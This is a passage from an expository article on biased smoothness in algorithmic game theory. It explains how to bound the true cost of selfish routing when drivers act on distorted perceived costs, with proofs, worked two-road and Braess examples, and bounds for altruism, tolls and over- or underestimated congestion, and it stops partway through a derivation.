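# Biased smoothness: bounding the true cost when agents optimize a distorted version of the game

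## True costs, perceived costs and the price of anarchy

Biased smoothness is a proof technique from algorithmic game theory, the field that studies how well a shared system performs when each user acts in their own interest. The technique gives an upper limit on how costly an outcome can be when agents act on a distorted version of their costs. A commuter may give extra weight to the risk of an unusual delay, care about the drivers behind her, face a toll, or misjudge the traffic. In each case, the cost she acts to minimize (her *perceived cost*) differs from the *true cost* by which an observer judges the outcome. Any such difference is a *bias*, whether it comes from a mistake, a preference or deliberate design.

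Biased smoothness extends plain smoothness, an older technique for agents who act on their true costs. Both are easiest to follow in an example with two roads.

### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the example in 1920. One unit of traffic has to get from one town to another by a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road takes an hour however many drivers use it, and the narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic is on it.

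The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so no driver has a reason to choose the wide one. All drivers take the narrow road and spend an hour travelling, for a total cost of 1. If a planner assigned a fraction x of them to the narrow road, the total cost would be x² + (1 − x), which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 0.75. Half the drivers would then need an hour, as before, and the other half only thirty minutes. Drivers choosing for themselves would not keep to this split, because anyone on the wide road could save time by switching. The total cost when drivers choose selfishly is therefore 1/0.75 = 4/3 of the optimum.

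The general model replaces the two roads with any network and allows many origins and destinations. Each road e has a cost function c_e that gives the cost per driver at each load. An *equilibrium* is an assignment of traffic to paths in which no driver could lower her cost by taking another path. The *social cost* SC is the sum over all roads of load times cost per driver, and OPT is the lowest social cost of any assignment. The *price of anarchy* (PoA) is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by OPT. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed measuring the effect of selfish behaviour by such a ratio, and Papadimitriou coined the name.

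Pigou's example is the worst case for a large class of networks. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in any network where every road's cost is a straight-line function of its load (an *affine* cost, ax + b with a and b not negative). With other cost functions, the ratio can be larger. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours instead of x, selfish drivers still all take it and spend an hour, but the optimum drops to about 0.28, so the ratio is about 3.5. Higher powers increase it without limit. For arbitrary increasing costs, Roughgarden and Tardos instead proved that the equilibrium costs no more than an optimal routing of twice as much traffic.

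All of this assumes a *large-traffic* (nonatomic) game, in which each driver is too small to affect congestion. All equilibria in such a game have the same social cost, so specifying the worst one makes no difference. It does matter in a *finite* (atomic) game, which has a limited number of players who each noticeably affect congestion. For example, two drivers might choose between a wide road that costs 1 and a narrow road that costs half the number of drivers on it. If they split up, the total cost is 1.5, and this is an equilibrium because the driver on the wide road would raise the narrow road's cost to 1 by switching, and so gain nothing. If both take the narrow road, the total is 2, and this is also an equilibrium because neither gains by moving. Players in a finite game must account for the congestion they would add to a new road, which can keep them in a bad arrangement. For affine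 costs, the worst-case price of anarchy is 5/2 in finite games, compared with 4/3 in large-traffic games.

Finite games approach the large-traffic model as the number of players grows, under certain conditions. In *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020) proved convergence when each player's weight also shrinks to zero. They also studied players who keep their full weight but take part with ever smaller probability. Traffic then stays random even in the limit, and its average matches an equilibrium of a large-traffic game with altered costs. Large-traffic results can fail when the number of players grows but the impact of each does not vanish. For such games, *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) cites a result that a toll equal to the cost a driver imposes on others yields a worse price of anarchy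 than no toll, although the same toll is optimal in the large-traffic model.

### Where 4/3 comes from

The smoothness method gets the 4/3 bound from one inequality about single roads. A cost function c is *(λ, μ)-smooth*, for constants λ ≥ 0 and μ < 1, if for every pair of loads x and x′

c(x)x′ ≤ λ c(x′)x′ + μ c(x)x.

We can read x as the load on a road at equilibrium and x′ as its load in the optimum. The left side is then the total cost if the optimal number of drivers used the road but each incurred the equilibrium cost. The inequality bounds this total by a weighted sum of the road's true total costs at equilibrium and in the optimum.

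For c(x) = x, the constants λ = 1 and μ = 1/4 work because the inequality becomes xx′ ≤ x′² + x²/4, which rearranges to (x′ − x/2)² ≥ 0. The same constants work for every affine cost ax + b. Multiplying the inequality by a and adding bx′ to both sides gives the required inequality without the term bx/4 on the right. That term is never negative, so the inequality still holds when it is added.

Getting from one road to a whole network takes two steps. Let f be an equilibrium and f* an optimal assignment, and freeze the cost of every road at its equilibrium level. At these frozen costs each driver is already on a cheapest path, so rerouting everyone according to f* cannot make the total smaller:

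SC(f) = Σ c_e(f_e) f_e ≤ Σ c_e(f_e) f*_e.

Now apply smoothness to each road on the right, with x = f_e and x′ = f*_e. The sum is at most λ·OPT + μ·SC(f). Subtracting μ·SC(f) from both sides and dividing by 1 − μ gives

SC(f) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · OPT,

and with (1, 1/4) the factor is 4/3. Pigou's roads meet every step with equality. On the narrow road x = 1 and x′ = 1/2, so that both sides of the smoothness inequality equal 1/2, and the wide road leaves no slack either. No choice of constants can therefore improve on 4/3 for affine costs.

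This argument is popular because it depends only on the cost functions, not on the layout of the network, and because it uses the equilibrium assumption only once, to compare what each driver does with what she would do in the optimum. Roughgarden (2015) built a general theory on this limited use of equilibrium in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*. He defined smoothness for finite games by a corresponding inequality, which affine congestion games satisfy with constants (5/3, 1/3), giving the bound 5/2. He also showed that such bounds hold for players who learn from repeated play but never settle into an equilibrium.

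In the proof, drivers compare paths by the cost function c, which justifies the frozen-cost step, and the observer adds up the same c to get the social cost. When drivers are biased, they compare paths by a different function from the one the observer adds up.

### One game to play and another to judge by

Meir and Parkes (2016), in *Playing the Wrong Game*, set up the problem as a pair of games on the same network. In the game G each road has its true cost c. In the game Ĝ it has the perceived cost ĉ, which may differ from one type of agent to another. Agents play Ĝ, so the equilibria of Ĝ determine where the traffic goes, and the observer then charges that traffic the true costs of G. The *biased price of anarchy* (BPoA) is

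BPoA = (true social cost of the worst equilibrium of Ĝ) / (OPT of G).

If ĉ = c the two games coincide and this is the ordinary price of anarchy.

A bias can lower the true cost. Suppose Pigou's drivers all act as if the load on a road were twice the real load. They perceive the narrow road's cost as 2x, which equals the wide road's cost of 1 when half of them are on each. This split is optimal, with a true cost of 0.75 and a BPoA of 1, so the bias removes all the inefficiency of selfish routing.

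Bias can also do more damage than selfishness alone. Suppose the narrow road takes x/2 hours, so the trip takes thirty minutes when all the traffic uses it. Unbiased drivers all take this road, which is optimal, and the price of anarchy is 1. Now suppose that no driver knows the narrow road exists, which Meir and Parkes point out is equivalent to perceiving its cost as infinite. Everyone spends an hour on the wide road and the BPoA is 2, well above the bound of 4/3 for unbiased drivers with affine costs. The ratio grows without limit as the narrow road gets faster. A guarantee for biased agents therefore requires an inequality that involves both c and ĉ, and biased smoothness provides one.

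*The Burden of Risk Aversion in Mean-Risk Selfish Routing* (Nikolova and Stier-Moses, 2014) defines a price of risk aversion, which divides the equilibrium cost with risk-averse drivers by the equilibrium cost with risk-neutral drivers, instead of by the optimal cost. This separates the effect of the bias from that of selfishness. For the Pigou drivers who double the load, a ratio of this kind would be 0.75, while the BPoA is 1. In a large-traffic game, multiplying this ratio by the game's ordinary price of anarchy gives the BPoA.

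### Which cost should count

Judging outcomes by true cost seems reasonable when the bias is a mistake but is harder to defend when the bias is a preference. Agents minimize ĉ, so one might argue that ĉ is what they care about and that an observer who adds up c measures the wrong thing. Meir and Parkes raise this objection and give two answers. First, the social cost may be the objective of the system's designer or of an analyst, who is entitled to care about total travel time (an analyst with a different goal would use a different G). Second, the agents may be wrong about their own interests, for example because they don't know some of the roads, are unsure how much traffic there is, or attach the wrong probabilities to rare events.

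Neither answer quite covers a traveller who knows the odds and dislikes uncertainty, because she isn't making a mistake. A designer may still count hours, but the resulting bound then applies to hours and not to how well off she is. Work on risk-averse routing tends to side with the designer. Nikolova and Stier-Moses use total expected delay because a planner works on a longer time scale than any one traveller and is therefore likely to be closer to risk-neutral. *Asymptotically tight bounds for inefficiency in risk-averse selfish routing* (2015) adds the practical point that comparing populations with different degrees of risk aversion requires the same units for all of them, and the meaning of a sum of risk-averse costs would change with each population.

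The choice between true and perceived costs can change the price of anarchy considerably even when behaviour stays the same. Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*, study finite games with one parameter for how strongly players perceive the load that others cause and another for how strongly the designer counts it. They apply this to a model in which players queue in random order on each resource and are delayed only by those ahead of them. If every player assumes that she will be last in every queue, the players behave as they would in an ordinary congestion game. The price of anarchy is then the familiar 5/2 when measured by the delays that players fear, but 2 when measured by the delays that they actually suffer.

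In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) judge outcomes by the original social cost, arguing that differing perceptions do not affect the system's overall performance. They also observe that if the social cost is the sum of individual costs, and each of n players gives the same weight β to the costs of the others, then the sum of perceived costs is (1 − β + βn) times the true social cost in every outcome. This factor cancels in the ratio, so true and perceived costs give the same price of anarchy in this case.

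The cancellation fails when the weights are unequal. The sum of perceived costs then counts player i's own cost 1 + Σ_{j≠i} β_j times. This factor leaves out her own β_i, so her cost counts for less the more altruistic she is. Adding up perceived costs therefore gives the most weight to the delays of the most selfish players, which few people would want from a measure of social cost. I think this is a better argument for using true cost in the altruistic case than the appeal to system performance.

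### The zero point of the scale

Even when we measure true cost, we must decide what to include in it. If every driver must take an access road that costs b before reaching Pigou's two roads, route choices don't change, because b is the same on both routes. But the equilibrium now costs 1 + b and the optimum 0.75 + b. With b = 1 the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.14, and with b = 9 it falls to 1.03, although the waste is always 0.25. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, use such a road to argue that the usual ratio depends on arbitrary modelling choices. The 4/3 bound still holds, because an affine cost plus a constant is still affine, but it is no longer tight for this game. Adding a constant only to the *perceived* cost of every route changes neither behaviour nor the BPoA.

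As a remedy, Shilov and colleagues propose measuring savings instead of costs. Each agent has a reservation cost, the cost at which she would rather not travel, and her saving is that cost minus her actual cost. The new ratio divides the highest achievable total savings by the total savings at the worst equilibrium. A common access road raises the reservation cost and the actual cost by the same amount, so it does not change the ratio. But computing the ratio requires knowing the reservation cost, which is hard to observe. In Pigou's example, a reservation cost of 2 gives a ratio of 1.25/1 = 1.25, and a reservation cost of 5 gives 4.25/4, about 1.06.

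The result also depends on how the savings are combined. Shilov and colleagues compare no toll with a toll of 4 in a small example with two travellers. No toll does better when savings are added up (a ratio of 1.055, against 1.086 with the toll), the toll does better when they are multiplied (1.057, against 1.134 without it), and the ratio is 1.143 in both cases when only the worse-off traveller is considered. The choice of measure also mattered in their simulation of Zurich's road network with 14,178 trips. Raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 francs per kilometre clearly improved efficiency when they added up savings, but not under the other two measures.

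## The biased smoothness inequality and its proof

The bound of 4/3 came from an inequality in the true cost c alone. An example with two roads shows that when drivers act on a perceived cost ĉ, two such inequalities, one for the true costs and one for the perceived costs, are not enough.

### Two efficient games with a bad outcome

One unit of traffic chooses between a wide road that costs 1 and a narrow road that costs x/4, where x is the load on the narrow road. Suppose that every driver acts as if the load on a road were eight times the real load, an *exaggeration factor* α of 8. The wide road still appears to cost 1, because its cost does not depend on the load, but the narrow road appears to cost 8x/4 = 2x. These apparent costs are equal when half the drivers are on each road, so this is the equilibrium. The true cost per driver is 1 on the wide road and 1/8 on the narrow road, for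 a total of 1/2 + 1/16 = 0.5625. The optimum is for everyone to take the narrow road, for a total of 0.25, so the BPoA is 0.5625/0.25 = 2.25.

Each game has a low price of anarchy by itself. In the true game G, unbiased drivers all take the narrow road, which is optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1. In the perceived game Ĝ, with costs 1 and 2x, the equilibrium has a perceived total of 1. The best assignment puts a quarter of the drivers on the narrow road and has a perceived total of 0.875, so the price of anarchy is 8/7, or about 1.14. Both games have affine costs and are (1, 1/4)-smooth.

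The two games rank assignments differently. Sending everyone down the narrow road costs 0.25 in G but 2 in Ĝ, twice as much as the equilibrium. Smoothness of Ĝ only compares perceived totals with each other, so it does not bound true totals.

Meir and Parkes show with a family of such games that the damage has no upper limit. With traffic scaled to one unit, the narrow road costs 2x/α, so drivers with exaggeration factor α always perceive a cost of 2x and split evenly. The optimal cost falls towards zero as α grows, and the ratio of the true cost to the optimal cost is (α + 1)/4 when α ≥ 4.

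### The inequality

What we need is a condition that ties ĉ to c. A cost function c is *(λ̂, μ̂)-biased-smooth* with respect to ĉ, for constants λ̂ ≥ 0 and μ̂ < 1, if for every pair of loads x and x′

c(x)x + ĉ(x)(x′ − x) ≤ λ̂ c(x′)x′ + μ̂ c(x)x.

As before, x is the load on a road at equilibrium and x′ is its load in the optimum. The first term on the left is the road's true total cost at equilibrium. The second is the change in its total perceived cost when the number of drivers goes from x to x′ and the perceived cost per driver stays fixed at ĉ(x). This change is positive if the road has more drivers in the optimum and negative if it has fewer. The right side contains only true costs and has the same form as in ordinary smoothness.

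On the narrow road of the example, c(x) = x/4 and ĉ(x) = 2x. Inserting these and multiplying by 4 gives

8xx′ ≤ λ̂x′² + (7 + μ̂)x².

With μ̂ = 0, the smallest λ̂ that works for all loads is 16/7, because the right side minus the left is then (4x′ − 7x)²/7. These constants also satisfy the wide road's inequality, x′ ≤ λ̂x′ + μ̂x. By the theorem below, they give a bound of 16/7, or about 2.29, slightly above the actual ratio of 2.25. If the narrow road's cost is 7x/32 instead of x/4, the ratio is exactly 16/7, so the bound cannot be improved at this level of exaggeration.

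### The proof

Let f be an equilibrium of Ĝ and f* an optimal assignment in G. Freeze the perceived cost of every road at its equilibrium level. No rerouting of the traffic can then lower the total perceived cost:

Σ ĉ_e(f_e) f_e ≤ Σ ĉ_e(f_e) f*_e.

This is the *variational inequality*, the frozen-cost step of the ordinary proof with ĉ in place of c. It holds because at equilibrium every driver is on a path with the lowest perceived cost to her.

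It follows that Σ ĉ_e(f_e)(f*_e − f_e) is zero or positive, so adding it to the true social cost cannot make that cost smaller:

SC(f) ≤ SC(f) + Σ ĉ_e(f_e)(f*_e − f_e).

The social cost is itself a sum over roads, so we can collect the terms on the right road by road:

SC(f) ≤ Σ [c_e(f_e) f_e + ĉ_e(f_e)(f*_e − f_e)].

Each bracket is the left side of the biased smoothness inequality with x = f_e and x′ = f*_e. Applying the inequality to every road gives

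SC(f) ≤ Σ [λ̂ c_e(f*_e) f*_e + μ̂ c_e(f_e) f_e] = λ̂·OPT + μ̂·SC(f).

Subtracting μ̂·SC(f) and dividing by 1 − μ̂, which is positive, yields

SC(f) ≤ λ̂/(1 − μ̂) · OPT.

Since f was an arbitrary equilibrium of Ĝ, the BPoA is at most λ̂/(1 − μ̂).

In the example with eightfold exaggeration, both roads appear to cost 1 at equilibrium, so moving the half unit of traffic from the wide road to the narrow one changes the perceived total by −1/2 + 1/2 = 0. The first step of the proof therefore holds with equality. The bracket is 0 for the wide road and 0.5625 for the narrow road. The inequality replaces 0.5625 with 16/7 × 0.25, or about 0.571, and this replacement accounts for the whole gap between the bound and the actual ratio.

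The proof does not assume that f* is optimal, so the bound holds against any other assignment of the same traffic. It does make two assumptions about the bias. First, all drivers must perceive the same ĉ_e on a road. Otherwise the terms do not combine into one bracket per road, so populations with unequal biases need a different argument. Second, the perceived cost of a path must be the sum of the perceived costs of its roads. This fails for a driver who adds the standard deviation of her travel time to its average. If two independent roads have standard deviations of 3 and 4 minutes, the trip has a standard deviation of 5 minutes, not 7. In *The Impact of Worst-Case Deviations in Non-Atomic Network Routing Games* (2016), Kleer and Schäfer derive separate smoothness bounds for biases that belong to whole paths, motivated mainly by such drivers.

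### Unbiased drivers and ideal tolls

If ĉ = c, the left side becomes c(x)x + c(x)(x′ − x) = c(x)x′. This is the left side of the ordinary smoothness inequality, so every (λ, μ)-smooth cost function is biased-smooth with the same constants, and the bound reduces to the ordinary price of anarchy bound.

The opposite extreme is a bias that makes drivers behave ideally. A *marginal-cost toll* charges each driver the delay she causes to the others on the road, which is xc′(x), where c′ is the rate at which the cost rises with the load. Drivers then act on ĉ(x) = c(x) + xc′(x). Write h(x) = c(x)x for the true total cost on a road. Its derivative is exactly this ĉ(x), so the left side of the inequality becomes

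h(x) + h′(x)(x′ − x).

As a function of x′, this expression is the tangent to h at x. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so the expression is at most h(x′) = c(x′)x′. The constants are therefore (1, 0) and the BPoA is 1, as Meir and Parkes show. The argument requires h to be convex, which holds for affine costs and for all polynomial costs with non-negative coefficients. The BPoA here counts only travel costs, not the tolls drivers pay.

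The same picture works for any bias. As a function of x′, the left side is a straight line through the point (x, h(x)) with slope equal to the perceived cost ĉ(x). On Pigou's narrow road, h(x) = x² and the equilibrium load is 1. The tangent there has slope 2, but selfish drivers perceive a cost of 1, so their line is flatter than the tangent. At the optimal load of 1/2, the line is at height 1/2 and the curve is at 1/4, and the term μ·h(1) = 1/4 exactly covers the difference. Under the eightfold exaggeration, the curve is x²/4 and the equilibrium load is 1/2. The tangent there has slope 1/4, but drivers perceive a cost of 1, so their line is steeper than the tangent and lies above the curve at higher loads. At the optimal load of 1, the line is at 0.5625 and the curve is at 0.25.

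### Exaggeration in a quadratic Braess network

Moderate exaggeration can correct the slope without overshooting. Meir and Parkes illustrate this with a variant of the network that Dietrich Braess used to show that an extra road can slow everyone down. One unit of traffic travels from s to t via a, b or both. The roads from s to a and from b to t cost x² at load x. The roads from s to b and from a to t cost 1 at any load. A shortcut from a to b is free.

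Unbiased drivers all go from s to a, over the shortcut to b, and on to t. Each driver's cost is 1 + 1 = 2, and none can lower it by switching, because the alternative roads also cost 1. The optimum sends about 15% of the traffic over the shortcut and divides the rest equally between the two outer routes, at a total cost of about 1.230. The price of anarchy is therefore 1.626, the highest possible for quadratic costs on any network.

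If every driver instead exaggerates the load threefold, the quadratic roads appear to cost (3x)² = 9x², and the other roads look unchanged. When half the traffic takes each outer route, a quadratic road appears to cost 2.25. The route over the shortcut then appears to cost 4.5, compared with 3.25 for an outer route, so nobody takes it. Each driver's true cost is 1/4 + 1 = 1.25, and the ratio drops from 1.626 to 1.016.

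The remaining 1.6% comes from all drivers avoiding the shortcut when a few should use it. An exaggeration factor of √3 would be ideal, because drivers would then perceive a cost of 3x², which is the true cost plus the marginal-cost toll. For any factor of 2 or more the shortcut is empty, so the ratio on this network stays at 1.016 however large the factor.

On some other networks, the same bias raises the true cost. Suppose two parallel roads cost 1 and x²/4. Unbiased drivers all choose the second road, which is optimal and costs 0.25. Drivers who exaggerate traffic threefold perceive its cost as 9x²/4, so a third of them take the first road. The true cost rises to about 0.407, which is 1.63 times the optimum. A bias that removes nearly all the inefficiency on one network thus creates about as much on another. Since the constants λ̂ and μ̂ depend only on the cost functions and the bias, the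 bound they give must hold on both networks. No valid bound for quadratic costs and threefold exaggeration can therefore be below 1.63.

### Which features of ĉ matter

Two further consequences, derived here from the proof rather than taken from a paper, make the inequality easier to apply.

Multiplying the perceived cost of every road by the same constant κ > 0 changes no comparison between paths, so it leaves the equilibria unchanged, and we may test the inequality with κĉ in place of ĉ. For example, drivers who count minutes choose the same routes as drivers who count hours. Suppose that ĉ = 60c. On a road with a constant cost of 1, the inequality reads 60x′ − 59x ≤ λ̂x′ + μ̂x, so λ̂ must be at least 60. If we consider only μ̂ ≥ 0, the resulting bound is at least 60, even though the drivers have no real bias. Dividing ĉ by 60 first gives the usual bound of 4/3 for affine costs.

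Allowing a negative μ̂ would have the same effect. To see this, move the term μ̂c(x)x to the left side of the inequality and multiply everything by κ. If ĉ satisfies the inequality with (λ̂, μ̂), then κĉ satisfies it with (κλ̂, 1 − κ(1 − μ̂)), and these constants give the same bound. With κ = 1/(1 − μ̂), the second constant disappears and the condition becomes

c(x)x + κĉ(x)(x′ − x) ≤ ρ c(x′)x′,

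where ρ = λ̂/(1 − μ̂) is the bound on the BPoA. To prove a bound, it is therefore enough to find one scale κ at which this inequality holds. The scale must be the same for all roads. In the eightfold example, drivers multiply the narrow road's cost by 8 and the wide road's by 1, and this difference causes the damage.

The second consequence concerns loads. The proof uses ĉ only at the equilibrium loads f_e. What drivers would think of a road at some other load matters only because it helps to determine where the equilibrium is. But the sum runs over every road, including those that nobody uses. On an empty road x = 0, and the inequality reduces to

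ĉ(0) ≤ λ̂ c(x′)

whenever the optimum uses the road. An overestimate of an empty road therefore affects the bound even though nobody is on the road to experience its true cost.

The hidden road from the earlier example, with its BPoA of 2, is such a case. Its perceived cost is infinite, so no finite λ̂ satisfies the condition. But we can lower the perceived cost of the narrow road to 1. Drivers are then indifferent between the roads, and the same traffic is still an equilibrium. The narrow road's true cost at its optimal load is 1/2, so λ̂ = 2 and μ̂ = 0 satisfy the inequality at the loads that occur in this game, and the bound equals the actual ratio. Choosing the constants this way requires knowing the equilibrium and the optimum in advance. Requiring them to hold for all loads is stricter, but it gives a guarantee for every network before anyone knows where the traffic will go.

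Such general constants exist only if perceived costs stay within fixed factors of true costs. Setting x′ = 0 in the inequality gives ĉ(x) ≥ (1 − μ̂)c(x), so drivers cannot see a costly road as free. For affine costs, doubling the load at most doubles the cost per driver, so setting x′ = 2x gives ĉ(x) ≤ 4λ̂c(x). Meir and Parkes prove both limits, and their more general form of the second also covers other smooth cost functions.

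### From tolls and altruism to a general method

The argument first appeared for particular biases. Marginal-cost tolls are optimal in theory, but they may be needed on every road and may be arbitrarily large. *On the Efficiency of Restricted Tolls in Non-atomic Network Routing Games* (Bonifaci, Salek and Schäfer, 2010; published at a conference in 2011) therefore studies tolls with a cap on each road. Its scheme charges the marginal-cost toll where the cap allows it and the capped amount elsewhere, and a smoothness argument bounds the cost of the resulting traffic. *Strategic Behavior in Network Routing*, a set of lecture slides by Schäfer (2012), makes the separation between the two games explicit. Drivers respond to travel time plus toll, but the efficiency measure counts only travel time.

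Also in 2011, Chen and colleagues adapted Roughgarden's smoothness to finite games with altruistic players, each of whom acts on a weighted average of her own cost and the social cost. Their definition covers only this type of perceived cost. Meir and Parkes found this restriction puzzling because the same idea works for any perceived cost ĉ.

Meir and Parkes stated the general inequality in a November 2014 draft, calling it "perceived smoothness". The draft's title mentions only risk-averse agents, but the draft also covers altruism and drivers who differ in how strongly they respond to tolls. The title of their 2015 workshop paper refers to behavioural biases in general, and the 2018 conference version introduces the name "biased smoothness" and credits the earlier work on tolls and altruism. By then their main interest had moved to populations whose agents have different biases.

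Smoothness bounds extend to players who randomize or coordinate their choices, but this adds nothing in large-traffic games, because all such equilibria have the same social cost. Meir and Parkes argue that the method is still valuable in these games because its bounds are also robust to agents who do not act on the true costs.

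## Altruism, tolls and exaggerated congestion

To apply biased smoothness to a particular bias, we need constants λ̂ and μ̂ for it. Here we find them for drivers who are altruistic, respond to tolls, or act as if roads carried more or less traffic than they do. We assume a large-traffic game and a bias that all drivers share. On affine roads these biases lead to the same perceived cost, so one formula covers them all.

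### Why the biases coincide on affine roads

Chen and colleagues' model of altruism has a version for large-traffic games. In Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, a player minimizes 1 − β times her own cost plus β times the social cost, so β = 0 is pure selfishness and β = 1 pure altruism. One driver among very many hardly changes the social cost. What matters is therefore the rate at which the social cost rises as traffic joins a road, which is c(x) + xc′(x): the driver's own cost plus the delay she causes to others. The weighted average is

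(1 − β)c(x) + β(c(x) + xc′(x)) = c(x) + βxc′(x).

A selfish driver who pays the marginal-cost toll xc′(x) has the same perceived cost, but her β measures how heavily she weighs money against time. Suppose the toll authority values an hour of delay at 20 francs. A driver who values her time at 40 francs an hour then gives the toll half its intended weight (β = 0.5), and one who values it at 10 francs gives it double weight (β = 2). Meir and Parkes assume that the authority cannot observe β and ask what the standard toll achieves as β varies. The standard toll changes with the traffic. In *When are Marginal Congestion Tolls Optimal?*, Meir and Parkes point out that such a toll requires monitoring but is easy to compute, whereas fixed tolls typically depend on the optimal traffic and often take extensive computation.

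Drivers with exaggeration factor α act as if the cost of a road with x drivers were c(αx). Meir and Parkes (2014), in *Congestion Games with Distance-Based Strict Uncertainty*, explain such behaviour by caution. If traffic reports put 100 drivers on a road, a driver with uncertainty r believes the real number lies between 100/r and 100r. If she wants to minimize her worst-case cost, she plans for 100r drivers, so her exaggeration factor is α = r. A high r can mean that she has poor information or that she strongly dislikes risk.

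Some cautious drivers do not exaggerate in this way. In an example from the same paper, two roads cost 5 + x and 2 + x and carry loads of 3 and 5, so their true costs are 8 and 7. With r = 2 the worst-case costs are 11 and 12, and a driver who minimizes her worst-case cost takes the first road. Another driver with the same beliefs might minimize her worst-case regret, the largest amount by which her road could cost more than the other. Her regret could reach 11 − 4.5 = 6.5 on the first road but only 12 − 6.5 = 5.5 on the second, so she takes the second. Regret on one road depends on the load on the other, so no function c(αx) describes her behaviour.

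On an affine road with c(x) = ax + b, an altruist or toll payer perceives (1 + β)ax + b, and a driver who exaggerates congestion perceives αax + b. These are equal when

α = 1 + β.

A driver who doubles every load therefore chooses the same routes as a perfect altruist, even if she is thinking only of herself.

### Completing the square

For c(x) = ax + b and this perceived cost, the left side of the biased smoothness inequality simplifies to

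(1 + β)axx′ − βax² + bx′.

It must be at most λ̂(ax′² + bx′) + μ̂(ax² + bx) for all loads. On a road with a constant cost (a = 0), this requires λ̂ ≥ 1 and μ̂ ≥ 0. The terms with a require

(1 + β)xx′ ≤ λ̂x′² + (μ̂ + β)x².

The right side minus the left is a perfect square if 4λ̂(μ̂ + β) = (1 + β)². This equation therefore gives the smallest λ̂ for each μ̂, and the best bound always comes from one of the two ends of the permitted range:

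- With λ̂ = 1, we get μ̂ = (1 + β)²/4 − β = (1 − β)²/4, and the bound is 4/((1 + β)(3 − β)).
- With μ̂ = 0, we get λ̂ = (1 + β)²/(4β), which is also the bound.

The first bound is lower when β < 1 and the second when β > 1. They meet at β = 1, where both equal 1. Hence

BPoA ≤ 4/((1 + β)(3 − β)) for 0 ≤ β ≤ 1,

BPoA ≤ (1 + β)²/(4β) for β ≥ 1.

Meir and Parkes list both pairs of constants and credit the pair for β ≤ 1 to Chen and colleagues.

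| β | α | λ̂ | μ̂ | Bound on BPoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1.333 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1/16 | 1.067 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4/3 | 0 | 1.333 |
| 7 | 8 | 16/7 | 0 | 2.286 |

A moderate bias removes most of the worst-case excess cost, which falls from 33% to under 7% when drivers give others' delay half the weight of their own. Even if drivers exaggerate congestion fourfold, the worst case is no worse than with accurate perception.

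Examples with two roads show that neither formula can be improved. For β ≤ 1, the roads cost 1 and x/(1 + β). The second road's perceived cost is then x, so everyone takes it, at a true cost of 1/(1 + β). The optimum puts a fraction (1 + β)/2 of the drivers on that road and costs (3 − β)/4. The ratio of these two costs is exactly the first bound.

For β ≥ 1, let the roads cost 1 and ax, with a = 2β/(1 + β)². The optimum sends everyone down the second road at a cost of a. Biased drivers overreact to its congestion, so only a fraction (1 + β)/(2β) of them take it. The true cost is 1/2, and dividing it by the optimal cost a gives the second bound.

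Drivers who perceive congestion accurately and drivers who exaggerate it fourfold (α = 4) have the same worst-case ratio, 4/3, but reach it on different roads. Selfish drivers with accurate perception reach it on Pigou's roads, where drivers with α = 4 put a quarter of the traffic on the narrow road and the ratio is only 1.083. The worst case for α = 4 has a second road costing 3x/8. Unbiased drivers would all use that road, which gives the lowest possible cost, but a third of the drivers with α = 4 avoid it.

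Smoothness also closed a gap in the earlier results. For drivers who exaggerate congestion by a factor α, Meir and Parkes had proved upper bounds of (2 + 2α)/(3α) when α is between 1 and 2 and α/2 when it is larger, by comparing the function that drivers collectively minimize with the true social cost. At α = 8 the bound was 4, but their worst two-road example reached only 2.286. They noted that the gap would close if two roads were always the worst case. They could not show this, but the constants above imply it.

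### Underestimated congestion and spite

The first formula also holds when β lies between −1 and 0, because with λ̂ = 1 the constant μ̂ = (1 − β)²/4 is still below 1. The bound is again 4/((1 + β)(3 − β)), or 4/(α(4 − α)) in terms of the exaggeration factor α. Here α is between 0 and 1, which describes drivers who underestimate congestion. Sekar, Zheng and colleagues (2017) published this formula for misjudged congestion costs, including underestimates, in *Uncertainty in Multi-Commodity Routing Networks*.

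A negative β can also represent spite, since the driver then counts other people's delay as a benefit. Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, modelled users as partially altruistic or spiteful in this way. Chen and colleagues later remarked that their own model extends naturally to spite but that many results do not carry over directly. The affine bound does carry over, by the short argument above. It also remains tight, because the roads with costs 1 and x/(1 + β) still give the same ratio when β is negative. Both the argument and the tightness check are original derivations.

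If drivers perceive half the real load, then α = 1/2 and β = −1/2. The bound is 4/(0.5 × 3.5) = 16/7, or about 2.286, the same as for drivers who exaggerate the load eightfold. Two roads that cost 1 and 2x, where x is the fraction of drivers on the second road, reach this bound exactly. The second road appears to cost x, so everyone takes it, and the true cost is 2. The optimum puts a quarter of the drivers on the second road and costs 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875, so the ratio is 2/0.875 = 16/7.

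At equal factors of error, underestimating is much more harmful than overestimating:

| Factor of error | Worst case if drivers overestimate the load | Worst case if they underestimate it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.164 | 1.563 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.286 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 4.267 |
| 8 | 2.286 | 8.258 |

The asymmetry has a simple form, which is again an original observation. Replacing α with 4/α in one formula gives the other, so exaggeration factors of α and 4/α, such as 1 and 4 or 1/2 and 8, have the same worst case. The bound therefore depends only on how many times larger or smaller α is than the ideal factor of 2. Drivers who perceive congestion accurately react half as strongly to it as they should, so underestimating it takes them further from the ideal, while overestimating it at first brings them closer.

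### When overestimating helps on a given network

Sekar and colleagues prove that, for affine costs and a shared bias, an exaggeration factor between 1 and 2 never raises the true cost on any network above that of accurate perception, and a factor below 1 never lowers it. A better worst case alone would not guarantee an improvement on every network.

A variation on their argument shows how the cost changes along the way. Let A be the sum of a_e f_e² over all roads and B the sum of b_e f_e, so that the true social cost is A + B. Drivers with factor α reach an equilibrium that minimizes

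(α/2)A + B.

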